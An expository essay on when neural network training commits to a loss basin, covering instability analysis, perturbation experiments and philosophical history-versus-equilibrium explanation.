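# Early commitment to a loss basin, and explaining trained networks by both their history and their equilibrium

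## Two ways to explain an outcome, and what a loss basin is

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function does some job well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two training runs can start from identical weights, use the same data and reach the same accuracy, yet finish with quite different weights because the software shuffled the data differently. In the image classifiers that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, this sensitivity faded early in training, and after a certain point reshuffling the data no longer changed which region of possible weights the network ended up in.

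We can explain why a trained network is the way it is by recounting what happened during training, or by identifying a resting state that training would have reached from almost anywhere, so that the details of the route hardly matter. The finding about early sensitivity suggests a mixture, in which history explains which region the network enters and the resting state explains what happens afterward. To judge this mixture, we need to be clear about what the region is and what each kind of explanation involves.

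### Training as descent

The loss, L(w), is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights w does on its training data. Gradient descent lowers it by computing the direction in which the loss rises most steeply and taking a small step the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data is slow, so people usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Training often also includes data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping the images at random. SGD noise is the randomness from the batches and the augmentation, which differs from run to run even when the starting weights and settings are the same. A run's training trajectory is the sequence of weights it passes through.

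We can picture the loss as terrain. Each possible setting of the weights is a location, the loss there is the height, and training is a walk downhill. The whole terrain is called the loss landscape. With two weights, it would be an ordinary relief map. But ResNet-20, one of the smaller networks that Frankle and colleagues trained, has about 274,000 weights, and intuitions about valleys and ridges may be wrong in that many dimensions.

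### Two meanings of "basin"

People who work on loss landscapes don't all mean the same thing by "basin". Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complained that the word often refers loosely to any area of low loss, and proposed a stricter definition based on straight lines.

The straight-line test mixes two trained networks with weights W₁ and W₂, forming αW₁ + (1−α)W₂ for values of α between 0 and 1. Each mixture is itself a network, so we can measure its loss or error rate. The loss barrier is the highest value along the line minus the average at the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. From here on, unless otherwise stated, "basin" means a loss basin, a low-loss region in which any two trained networks have linear mode connectivity.

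The definition uses straight lines because earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between nearly any pair of good solutions. If curves were allowed, every trained network could count as being in the same basin, and there would be no point in asking which basin a run ends in. Straight lines do distinguish between networks. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks that started from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between two that started from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

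There are several ways to turn the test into a definition of a region. Neyshabur and colleagues require a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) on which the loss stays close to its average, with higher loss just outside. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) instead requires a convex set on which the loss behaves like a convex function up to a small tolerance, so the region can include the slopes as well as the floor. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues point out in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that a barrier between two networks shows they lie in different convex basins, but the absence of a barrier shows they share one only under extra assumptions. In an L-shaped valley, for example, a network at the corner has no barrier between it and a network at the end of either arm, yet the straight line between the two end networks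 crosses a region of high loss.

The other meaning of "basin" comes from the study of dynamics. A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a given procedure arrives at a given resting point. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines it as the set of points λ from which local search converges to a particular optimum. Its points are training settings rather than weights, but the definition applies directly to weights with gradient descent in place of local search.

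Loss basins and basins of attraction are different things. A network with random weights has a high loss, so it is in no loss basin, but it is in some basin of attraction because noiseless descent from it must end up somewhere. A loss basin with a flat floor can contain many resting points, each with its own basin of attraction. A basin of attraction also depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate may move its edges, whereas the barrier between two finished networks doesn't depend on how they were found.

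Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the dynamical sense. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then continued from various checkpoints with the noise switched off by computing the gradient over the full dataset. They used the endpoint of each noiseless run to identify the valley the noisy run had been occupying. Early checkpoints often led to different endpoints from later ones, and they describe a run that hops between valleys for a while and then freezes into one. That description makes sense for basins of attraction, but a run still high on the slopes has not yet entered a loss basin that it could hop out of. Yang and colleagues also judged whether two endpoints matched by the overlap in the test images they got wrong, not by the loss along a straight line between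 them, so their "freezing time" need not coincide with the moment when barriers vanish.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses both senses in the opening sentence of its abstract: low-loss paths often link basins of attraction, yet training stays inside a single convex basin. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab reconcile these observations by arguing that the landscape curves more sharply in the middle of such a path than at its ends, and that noise pushes a network away from sharply curved regions even where the loss is nearly level. Knowing where the loss is low is therefore not enough to predict where noisy training will go or stay.

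### Explaining by equilibrium

One way to explain why a population contains about as many males as females is to recount its history, including how many of each sex there were some generations back, which parents had sons and which had daughters, and who died young. This is a causal-sequence explanation, meaning one that cites the actual events that led to the outcome.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober drew attention to a different kind of answer in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). The standard example is an argument about the sex ratio. It is usually attributed to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who published it in 1930, although Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, traces the simplest mathematical version to Carl Düsing in 1884. The argument involves three generations. Suppose the second has m males and f females, who together produce the N individuals of the third. Each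 of those N has exactly one father and one mother, so the average male has N/m offspring and the average female has N/f.

If males are in excess, with m = 400, f = 200 and N = 1,200, the average son gives his parents three grandchildren and the average daughter gives them six. Parents with a tendency to produce daughters therefore have more grandchildren, who inherit the tendency, and the proportion of females rises. If females are in excess, parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren, and the proportion of males rises. At equal numbers, sons and daughters give their parents the same number of grandchildren on average, so selection favors no mix of offspring over another. An even ratio is a stable equilibrium because selection returns the population to it after a shift in either direction.

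Nothing in this argument mentions the ratio the population actually started with, or what happened in any particular year. That is what Sober was after. He held that one can explain such an outcome despite, in words that Pendergraft quotes in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, "considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions". The chronicle, for all its detail, leaves out something that the equilibrium explanation supplies, namely that a quite different chronicle would have ended in the same place. (Whether an equilibrium explanation is nonetheless causal in some more abstract way is in dispute, with Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, on one side and Pendergraft on the other.)

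The explanation requires facts about parental resources and mating habits, which determine the equilibrium, but not about the starting point or the path. Fisher's own version concerns the resources parents put into each sex. If raising the average son to independence takes resources c_m and the average daughter c_f, selection stops when m·c_m = f·c_f. If daughters take ten per cent more, the equilibrium is 110 males for every 100 females at the end of parental care. The argument also assumes random mating in a large population. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that where brothers mate with sisters, as in some parasitic wasps, selection favours a surplus of females.

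### More than one place to stop

This works because there is one resting point and almost every population ends up there. Pendergraft, following Sober, calls such an equilibrium global. A system reaches a local equilibrium only from a certain range of starting conditions, so an explanation of why it is there has to include the fact that it began inside that range. Some equilibria are more local than others, and these take more history to explain.

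Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, describes an example from genetics called heterozygote inferiority. A gene comes in two forms, A and a, and individuals with one copy of each are less fit than individuals with two copies of either. If, for illustration, AA individuals have a fitness of 1, aa individuals 0.9 and Aa individuals 0.8, the balance point is where A makes up one third of the gene copies. Above that share A spreads until a is gone, and below it A dies out. A population can therefore lose the better form of the gene just because that form was rare to begin with.

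The equilibrium explanation only partly accounts for why such a population consists entirely of aa individuals. It explains why the population ends up all AA or all aa, but not which of the two. We also need to know the starting frequency, or whatever event moved the frequency across the one-third mark. Sober adds that once selection has finished, one form of the gene is gone, so nobody can tell by looking at the population that another outcome was ever possible. Finished neural networks present much the same difficulty, which is why the informative experiments return to an intermediate checkpoint and run training again.

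### A ball and two wells

The smallest system with both features, a fork and a convergence, has one variable. Let the height of the landscape at position x be

V(x) = (x² − 1)²/4

This curve has two wells of equal depth, at x = −1 and x = +1, and a ridge of height 1/4 between them at x = 0. Let x move downhill at a speed equal to the slope:

dx/dt = x − x³

The motion stops at −1, 0 and +1. The ridge is unstable, since the slightest push to either side grows. The wells are stable.

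If x starts at 0.05 and is left alone, it drifts to the right and settles at +1. A kick of −0.1 at the start moves it to −0.05, on the other side of the ridge, and it settles at −1 instead. If the same kick comes once x has reached 0.8, it moves x to 0.7, still well to the right of the ridge, and x still settles at +1. Near the well, the remaining distance u = 1 − x obeys du/dt ≈ −2u, so it shrinks roughly as exp(−2t). Three units of time after this later kick, x is at about 0.9987, almost the same as the 0.9993 it would have reached without the kick.

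The sign and size of the final position have different explanations. The final x is positive because it began to the right of the ridge and no kick came early enough to carry it over, so its sign depends on its history. Its size is 1 because both wells are at distance 1 from the centre and every start except the ridge itself leads to one of them, so history is irrelevant to the size.

The example also shows that the time of "commitment", after which later disturbances no longer change the outcome, depends on the size and kind of disturbance, so both have to be specified. Starting from 0.05, x passes 0.1 after about 0.7 units of time, and from then on a kick of −0.1 cannot reverse its sign. A kick of −0.5 can still do so until about 2.4 units. Commitment is also different from being in a basin of attraction. x was in the basin of +1 from the start, when it was still almost at the top of the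 ridge, but noise could still have pushed it into the other basin before it was committed.

In real training, SGD noise pushes the network continually rather than once, and the relevant part of the loss landscape changes as training moves through it. Yang and colleagues built a two-valley model that includes both complications. As training proceeds in the model, the ridge between the valleys grows and the valleys flatten, so crossings become rarer and finally stop.

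### What a two-stage explanation has to establish

The example carries over to a trained network. The property we want to explain might be its final loss, its accuracy on new data, or its answer for one particular image. A two-stage explanation uses actual early events to explain which basin the network is in, and convergent dynamics to explain the property. It works only if three things are true.

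1. Disturbances early in training, of some stated kind and size, change which basin the network ends in.
2. The same disturbances later in training do not.
3. Throughout the basin, training brings the property to the same value.

If the first condition fails, the outcome doesn't depend on history, and an equilibrium explanation is enough. If the second fails, history keeps affecting the outcome, and the explanation has to cover all of it. The third is the easiest to take for granted. Suppose the right-hand well had a flat floor from 0.9 to 1.1. A late kick that moved x from 0.95 to 1.05 would leave it in the same well at the same height, and it would stay at 1.05. Knowing which well x is in would therefore not be enough to predict its final position.

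Even when all three hold, the first stage may not help explain a given property. History helps explain a property only if that property differs between basins. The size of x, for example, was 1 in both wells, so the choice of well explained nothing about it.

Even if the basin a run ends in depends on early events, some basins can be more likely than others. Yang and colleagues found that hopping between valleys tends to carry a run towards flatter ones. That tendency can explain why trained networks *usually* end in flat regions without describing their history, but explaining why a particular network ended in a particular valley also requires its history.

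There is some reason to treat the third claim separately from the other two. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a chapter, based on work by Yunis and colleagues in 2022, about networks that share the early part of their training. The endpoints of these networks span a convex region of low loss, which is a very good example of a loss basin. Yet only a small number of correct predictions were common to all the endpoints of a region, even though each endpoint was highly accurate. This result calls for a little caution, because the set of images that every network gets right shrinks as networks are added. Ten classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate and make their mistakes independently would all be right together on only about 35 per cent of images. Still, the loss was low across the whole region while the answers to individual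 images varied, so whether the third claim holds may well depend on the property in question.

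## Measuring when SGD noise stops changing the basin

To find out when SGD noise stops changing the basin, Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained networks and trained the copies separately. They called this instability analysis, and later researchers have mostly used some version of it.

### The procedure

Let T be the total number of training steps and k the step at which the copying happens.

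1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps. Call the resulting weights W_k.
2. Make two copies of W_k.
3. Train each copy for the remaining T − k steps, giving each its own random order of the data and its own random augmentation. Keep everything else the same. Call the results W₁ and W₂.
4. Form the mixtures αW₁ + (1−α)W₂ at 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error rate of each.
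5. Take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean error of the two ends.

Networks trained separately from the same checkpoint, like W₁ and W₂, are siblings. Writing E(W) for the error rate of a network with weights W, the instability of W_k is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1−α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

This is the barrier from the previous section, measured in error rate between two siblings. Although we measure it on finished networks, it describes the checkpoint they came from.

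Suppose the two siblings misclassify 8 per cent and 9 per cent of the test images, and the worst mixture on the line between them misclassifies 45 per cent. The siblings' mean error is 8.5 per cent, so the instability is 36.5 percentage points and the siblings are in different basins. If we copy the network later in training, and the siblings' errors are the same but the worst mixture misclassifies 9.3 per cent, the instability is 0.8 points.

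Frankle and colleagues call a network stable if the barrier is under 2 points. This margin allows for measurement noise and matches the small rises in error that earlier researchers found along curved low-loss paths. Each reported value is an average over nine combinations, from three random initialisations with three runs each. The average can hide an exception, since eight pairs with no barrier and one with a barrier of 9 points would average 1 point and count as stable. So "stable at step k" is best read as a claim about typical siblings.

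Every network is stable at k = T, since there is no training left in which the copies could diverge. We want to know how early stability appears. Comparing different values of k isolates the effect of early noise. Siblings copied at step 0 and siblings copied at step 2,000 all receive different noise after step 2,000, but only those copied at step 0 also receive different noise before it. If only the siblings copied at step 0 end up with a barrier between them, the noise in the first 2,000 steps made the difference.

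This comparison doesn't hold the size of the noise fixed. SGD noise comes from the gradients of particular batches, and those gradients change as the network learns, so late noise may be smaller than early noise. *The Butterfly Effect*, by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a single controlled perturbation instead. Instability analysis shows when ordinary training noise stops changing the basin, but not when the network can no longer be moved to another one.

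### What the 2020 experiments found

Frankle and colleagues tested five image classifiers. They trained LeNet, the smallest, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes.

When the copies were made before any training, only LeNet was stable, with error rising by less than one percentage point along the line. In the other four networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the networks at both ends were good classifiers.

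The barriers shrank as k increased, and all four of these networks became stable on test images well before the end of training. The table shows when each network became stable, and its error then and at the end of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
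| LeNet | MNIST | initialisation | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

The networks became stable while they still had much to learn, so their stability is not a trivial finding. ResNet-50 still got more than half of the test images wrong at epoch 18, and ResNet-20 had about three times its final error at step 2,000. Every network except LeNet was already much better than random guessing, though, so commitment came after learning was under way.

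Because instability declines gradually, the exact step in the table depends partly on the 2-point threshold. A stricter threshold would give later steps.

The measured onset of stability also depends on which images we use to measure the error. For LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training and test images gave essentially the same answer. For ResNet-50, the barrier was slightly higher on training images, so stability came later. For Inception-v3, the barrier on training images never fell below the threshold at any checkpoint tested. This matters because the basins are supposed to be in the landscape of the training loss. The Inception-v3 result shows that siblings that split late enough have little or no barrier in test error along the line between them, but it falls a little short of showing that they share a basin of the training loss.

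These results come from small, older image classifiers. Across just five of them, the time of commitment ranged from 0 to 20 per cent of training, which is a good reason not to quote any single percentage for neural networks in general.

### Could shorter training explain it?

Increasing k means that the copies start from a more developed network and have fewer steps left in which to drift apart. Having fewer steps might alone explain why the barriers disappear.

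To check, Frankle and colleagues copied ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at various steps k, but then trained every copy for the full T steps and restarted the learning-rate schedule. (In these networks the learning rate falls tenfold at step 32,000 and again at step 48,000, so without the restart a late copy would take only small steps.) The instability was indistinguishable from before. Two siblings copied at a stable checkpoint therefore stay in the same basin even after a full training run with separate noise at the original learning rates, and whatever makes them agree must be in the network's state at step k.

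The two CIFAR-10 networks become stable so early that a lack of remaining training steps was unlikely to be the reason. A copy of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 still has about 61,000 of its 63,000 steps left. That explanation is more plausible for ResNet-50, which becomes stable a fifth of the way through training, and the control covered only the CIFAR-10 networks. It seems reasonable to expect the same outcome on ImageNet, but that is an extrapolation.

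### Repetitions and variants

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran the same test using different terms, with a "parent" network that spawns "children" at a chosen epoch. They used the same barrier formula to define whether two children had reached the same basin. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version, the basin was settled within two to three epochs, and other architectures gave similar results. The earlier figure of 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 is about five epochs at 128 images a step. Differences in training settings or the choice of checkpoints could explain the gap. The two papers share two authors, Dziugaite and Roy, so this is more of an extension than an independent check.

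A separate group repeated the experiment in 2025. Di Carlo and colleagues trained several ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with a shared data order up to epoch k and independent orders afterwards, and found that the loss along the lines between siblings fell rapidly as k increased. The same happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and with the much deeper ResNet-110. Their numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2020 ones, because they define instability as the highest value on the line divided by the lowest. A rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a ratio of 2, although the difference is tiny. The qualitative pattern is the same, however. (They also found that a rise in curvature between siblings outlasts the rise in loss.)

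*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the copies instead receive identical noise and different data, so any barrier must come from the data. A checkpoint that is stable to reshuffling the examples might not be stable to changing them.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) cites the 2020 finding as one reason to expect that averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned language models (models given further training on particular material) will produce a good model. It also cites these models' great width and long training, both of which may make linear connectivity more likely. This is a sensible motivation for a method, but it extends the result well beyond the image classifiers in which Frankle and colleagues measured the timing.

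All of these tests take a lot of compute, since every value of k requires at least two more training runs. The local shape of the landscape, such as when it starts to look convex, probably doesn't offer a more convenient way to detect commitment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* measured the loss along the line between a pair of updates and found it convex nearly all the time, throughout training, and typically well before siblings had become linearly connected. The landscape can therefore look convex nearby while siblings are still going to end up in different basins.

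### Stability in pruned networks

Frankle and colleagues developed the test to find out why a pruning method that worked on small networks failed on larger ones. Earlier work had shown that one can delete most of the weights of a small trained network, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and train this sparse subnetwork to the accuracy of the full network.

The failures coincided with instability. A ResNet-20 with 16.8 per cent of its weights, reset to their initial values, was unstable and finished 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. When the surviving weights were reset to their values at step 500 instead, the subnetwork was stable and reached full accuracy. The corresponding point was step 1,000 for a VGG-16 with 1.5 per cent of its weights, and epoch 5 for a pruned ResNet-50. At these extreme levels of sparsity, subnetworks reached full accuracy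 only when they were stable.

Stability is correlated with success but doesn't guarantee it, because networks pruned still further fell short from every checkpoint tested. The correlation also doesn't extend to unpruned networks. An unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable at initialisation, yet its accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points around 91.7 per cent across three initialisations. Early noise can therefore determine an unpruned network's basin while having almost no effect on its overall accuracy, so we should look at other properties to see what the choice of basin might explain.

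### Agreeing with a sibling and staying put

Instability analysis compares the finished siblings with each other but not with the checkpoint they started from, so the table doesn't show that VGG-16 was in its final basin from step 1,000 onwards.

A network's final basin could be determined before the network is in it. Suppose a winding canyon opens into a wide bowl, and we release two balls halfway along the canyon and jostle them differently as they roll. Both reach the bowl, and no ridge separates the places where they stop. Their common destination was settled when we released them, before they were in the bowl. A straight line from the release point to the bowl would go up over the canyon wall.

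In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) drew a line from the weights at various steps of a run to the final weights of the same run, and checked for a rise in test loss at 100 points along it. He measured how far the loss rises on the way from the checkpoint to the end. The measure used for siblings, which compares the line with the mean of its two ends, would show a "barrier" even if the line went steadily downhill, because the line starts above the mean. For example, VGG-16 has an error of about 20 per cent at step 1,000 and 6.3 per cent at the end. The mean is about 13 per cent, so the "barrier" would be about 7 points.

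The loss hardly rose along the line from the untrained weights to the trained ones. It stayed close to its high initial level along most of the line for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and along nearly all of it for ResNet-50. The untrained network already performs at the level of guessing, so the mixtures have little room to be worse, and the lack of a rise isn't evidence that the two networks share a basin.

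After a small amount of training, barriers appeared. They were present from about step 16 in VGG-16 and ResNet-20 and from about step 256 in ResNet-50, and they disappeared much later:

| Network | Siblings agree from | No barrier to the run's own endpoint after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | step 8,000 |
| ResNet-50 | about step 22,500 (epoch 18) | step 50,000 |

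The ResNet-50 comparison assumes that both papers used the same schedule of about 112,600 steps, which puts epoch 18 a fifth of the way through training. In ResNet-20 the two moments coincide, within the precision of these measurements. In VGG-16 they are 7,000 steps apart. During those steps, SGD noise no longer changed which basin the network would reach, but there was still a barrier on the straight line between the network and its final weights.

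So a network can be committed to a loss basin before it reaches that basin. Until it gets there, commitment is more like being in a basin of attraction than in a loss basin, because it concerns where training will lead, allowing for some noise. This fits a two-stage explanation of the choice of basin quite well, since that explanation only requires that later noise not change the choice. But it undermines a picture in which the network first falls into a basin and then spends the rest of training settling inside it, because the network may still be moving toward the basin during some of the descent after commitment.

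In unpruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues compared siblings at every epoch and found that those copied at step 2,000 had essentially no barrier between them at any time. In the pruned VGG-16 reset to step 1,000, a barrier appeared soon after copying and disappeared by the end of training, so if we had compared those siblings halfway through, we would have said they were in different basins.

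We should also be careful about treating barriers as obstacles to training. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, studied the line from initial to final weights in ResNet-18 and found that its shape didn't reliably predict test accuracy. In one experiment, they started training from the weights at the top of a barrier. The loss there was higher than at an ordinary random start, but the network trained faster and ended up more accurate, with no barrier on the line from its new start to its new final weights. SGD doesn't follow straight lines, so a barrier on one needn't have obstructed it. These results don't bear directly on barriers between siblings, which are used to tell regions apart rather than to predict accuracy. But they do count against inferring from the barrier at step 1,000 that VGG-16 faced a difficult climb afterwards.

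### The same basin, but different points

Stability also doesn't mean that the siblings arrive at the same weights. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. In both networks, the siblings ended up separated by more than half the distance between the initial and final weights of a complete run. The fraction was about a half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Linear mode connectivity allows this separation because it requires only that the error stay low along the line between the siblings, however long that line is.

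Besides the linear test, Frankle and colleagues tried other measures of instability on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In unpruned networks, the distance between the siblings' weights declined smoothly with the logarithm of k, with no distinct change at the step where the barriers vanished. The number of images that two siblings classified differently was roughly the same for most values of k and had no visible relation to the barriers, so that count alone would give no reason to divide the training of these unpruned networks into an unstable phase and a stable one.

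## What the timing of commitment depends on

Instability analysis does not show whether late noise stops changing the basin because the noise is weak or because training no longer magnifies small differences. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by disturbing one of two copies of a network once, then giving both the same noise until the end of training.

### One disturbance, then identical noise

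They call this a spawn-and-perturb experiment.

1. Make two copies of a network at step t, as in instability analysis. Call their weights W_t.
2. Leave one copy alone and change the other to W_t + σε. The disturbance ε has the same overall size as the network's initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change about 1 per cent as large as those weights.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order, with the same augmentation.
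4. Measure the barrier in training loss between the results.

Rounding errors can differ from one run to the next on ordinary hardware, so Kwok and colleagues also made the computation deterministic. When they disturbed neither copy, the two finished with identical weights. Any difference at the end of the experiments therefore came from the disturbance.

The experiments used disturbances in two kinds of direction. A batch disturbance follows the gradient of one extra random batch, so it resembles an additional training step. A Gaussian disturbance is drawn at random in the same way as the initial weights, so it has no particular connection to the data.

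A single disturbance should produce a smaller barrier than continuing noise. Kwok and colleagues checked this by scaling the batch disturbance to the size of one step's SGD noise, and the resulting barriers were a lower bound on those between ordinary siblings. So if a single disturbance of that size produces a barrier, ordinary noise from the same step onwards would too, but ordinary noise might produce a barrier even when the single disturbance doesn't.

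### From one weight to a tenth of the network

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 2 per cent of training (the warm-up) and then fell steadily.

At initialisation, a batch disturbance with σ = 0.0001 was enough to produce a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of that scale to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was still enough. By their scaling, a change to one weight in a million is roughly a ten-millionth of the size of the initial network, well below the differences that hardware normally introduces. Two runs with the same starting weights and data order could therefore end up in different basins because of rounding.

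The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when they came 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at step 125, while the learning rate was still rising. Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10 per cent of the initial scale produced any barrier.

The disturbance needed to change the basin thus grew roughly a millionfold over the first half of training. Much of that growth came very early, but stability kept increasing long after SGD noise could no longer change the basin. The earlier figure of 3 per cent for ResNet-20 therefore applies only to disturbances about the size of SGD noise. Commitment is better thought of as a threshold that rises during training than as a moment when a network becomes fixed.

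The threshold also depends on the direction of the disturbance. At initialisation, both batch and Gaussian disturbances led to high barriers, which suggests that the sensitivity at that stage comes from the state of the network and has little to do with direction. Later, the network withstood Gaussian disturbances better than batch disturbances of the same size, so a network that is stable under random noise may still be sensitive to disturbances that training is likely to produce.

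### How far the comparison with chaos goes

Kwok and colleagues named the early sensitivity the butterfly effect, after the popular image of a butterfly whose wingbeat alters the weather. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, at least at first. Gradient descent could in principle behave this way. If two copies differ by a small amount δ, a step of noiseless descent changes the difference to approximately

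δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues of H measure curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, where the landscape bends downward as it does on top of a ridge, or if h exceeds 2/η, where each step overshoots the bottom of the valley. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the multiplier is 1.1, and a hundred steps enlarge the difference almost 14,000 times.

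Contrary to the equation, neither the measured distance between the copies nor the measured barrier grew exponentially over training. The growth curves were also nearly the same for every size of disturbance, whereas under the equation a disturbance ten times as large should leave ten times the difference. The equation assumes that δ stays small and that H applies along the whole path between the copies, so its failure over thousands of steps isn't very surprising. But nobody has yet shown what sets the rate of divergence.

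Training also differs from the weather because it eventually settles into a basin that small disturbances no longer change, while the weather stays sensitive to them. The comparison with chaos fairly describes how easily the basin can be changed at the start, but not how the difference grows or how long the sensitivity lasts.

### Disturbing the training rule

We can also disturb a network by briefly changing how it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, uses the term "forked-run experiment" for any design that continues training from one checkpoint several times, varying a single factor. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

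Researchers studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does no better than guessing on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. They copied the network at many points along this plateau, raised or lowered the copy's weight decay for a short period, and then returned the weight decay to its original value. Each copy started from the run's exact saved state at that point, including the state of the random-number generator. They then measured the barrier in test loss between the disturbed copy and the undisturbed run, using the weights each had when it first reached 95 per cent test accuracy.

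One network, trained to judge whether two integers had the same parity, fitted its training data by epoch 375. The barriers fell sharply only around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, and they stayed larger for stronger disturbances. The network therefore committed long after it had learned its training data, whereas the photograph classifiers in the 2020 experiments committed while they were still making many mistakes. The order of events also differs in some details between grokking tasks. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the network's responses to weight decay settled into a regular pattern.

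That pattern concerned when the network improved on new data. Once the pattern had formed, extra weight decay brought the improvement forward and reduced weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. This continued after the barriers had nearly vanished, when the disturbances could no longer send the network to a separate region. A claim that a network is committed therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the disturbance.

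### Settings that make training more or less stable

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained sibling networks from the same random weights under many settings. Because the siblings separated at step 0, the results indicate whether a network was stable from the start, but not when an unstable one would have become stable.

The simplest interesting case was a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. With SGD, the barrier was at most 0.05 percentage points of test error. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, raised it to 2.86 points at a high learning rate. Adding warm-up over the first 5 per cent of training reduced it to 0.23. Warm-up directly changed only the start of the run, so this is further evidence that early events determine whether siblings separate.

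Adam could produce barriers even in a network with no nonlinear units. With four layers, the barrier was 48 points at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 0.07 points at 0.001, about the same as with SGD. With eight layers, Adam led to barriers of around 70 points at both rates. Adam's effect on stability therefore depends on its learning rate and the depth of the network.

The barriers also depended on architecture and data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. When Altıntaş and colleagues gave each position its own filter, the siblings remained connected, which suggests that weight sharing caused the barriers. Harder datasets also led to larger barriers. Both results are consistent with the 2020 finding that LeNet, a fully connected network trained on easy data, was stable from initialisation.

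The spawn-and-perturb experiments tested several of the same settings in larger networks:

| Change | ResNets on CIFAR-10 (Kwok and colleagues) | Small networks (Altıntaş and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up | more stable | more stable |
| Adam instead of SGD | less stable | less stable, especially at high learning rates |
| Wider or shallower network | wide, shallow version more stable | shallower networks more stable |
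| Larger batches | conflicting statements | no significant effect |
| Weight decay | conflicting statements | no significant effect |

The wide, shallow network, an eight-layer ResNet with about as many weights as the ResNet-20, was the most stable of the individual variants. Combining it with a warm-up ten times as long made it more stable still, but disturbances at initialisation still produced barriers. These settings can make commitment happen earlier, but no combination that Kwok and colleagues tried made a ResNet committed from the first step.

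The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear. In their main text, Kwok and colleagues write that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but in their appendix they write the opposite about both. They also trained the large-batch runs for 10,000 steps and the standard ones for 25,000, so the same percentage of training fell at different steps.

Citations of the earlier work don't settle the question either. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* lists large batches among the factors that counteract SGD noise, citing Altıntaş and colleagues, who wrote that changing the batch size made no significant difference. In one of their comparisons, a two-layer linear network trained with Adam, the barrier did fall from 1.30 points to 0.11 when the batch grew from 1,024 examples to 30,000, but both figures are small.

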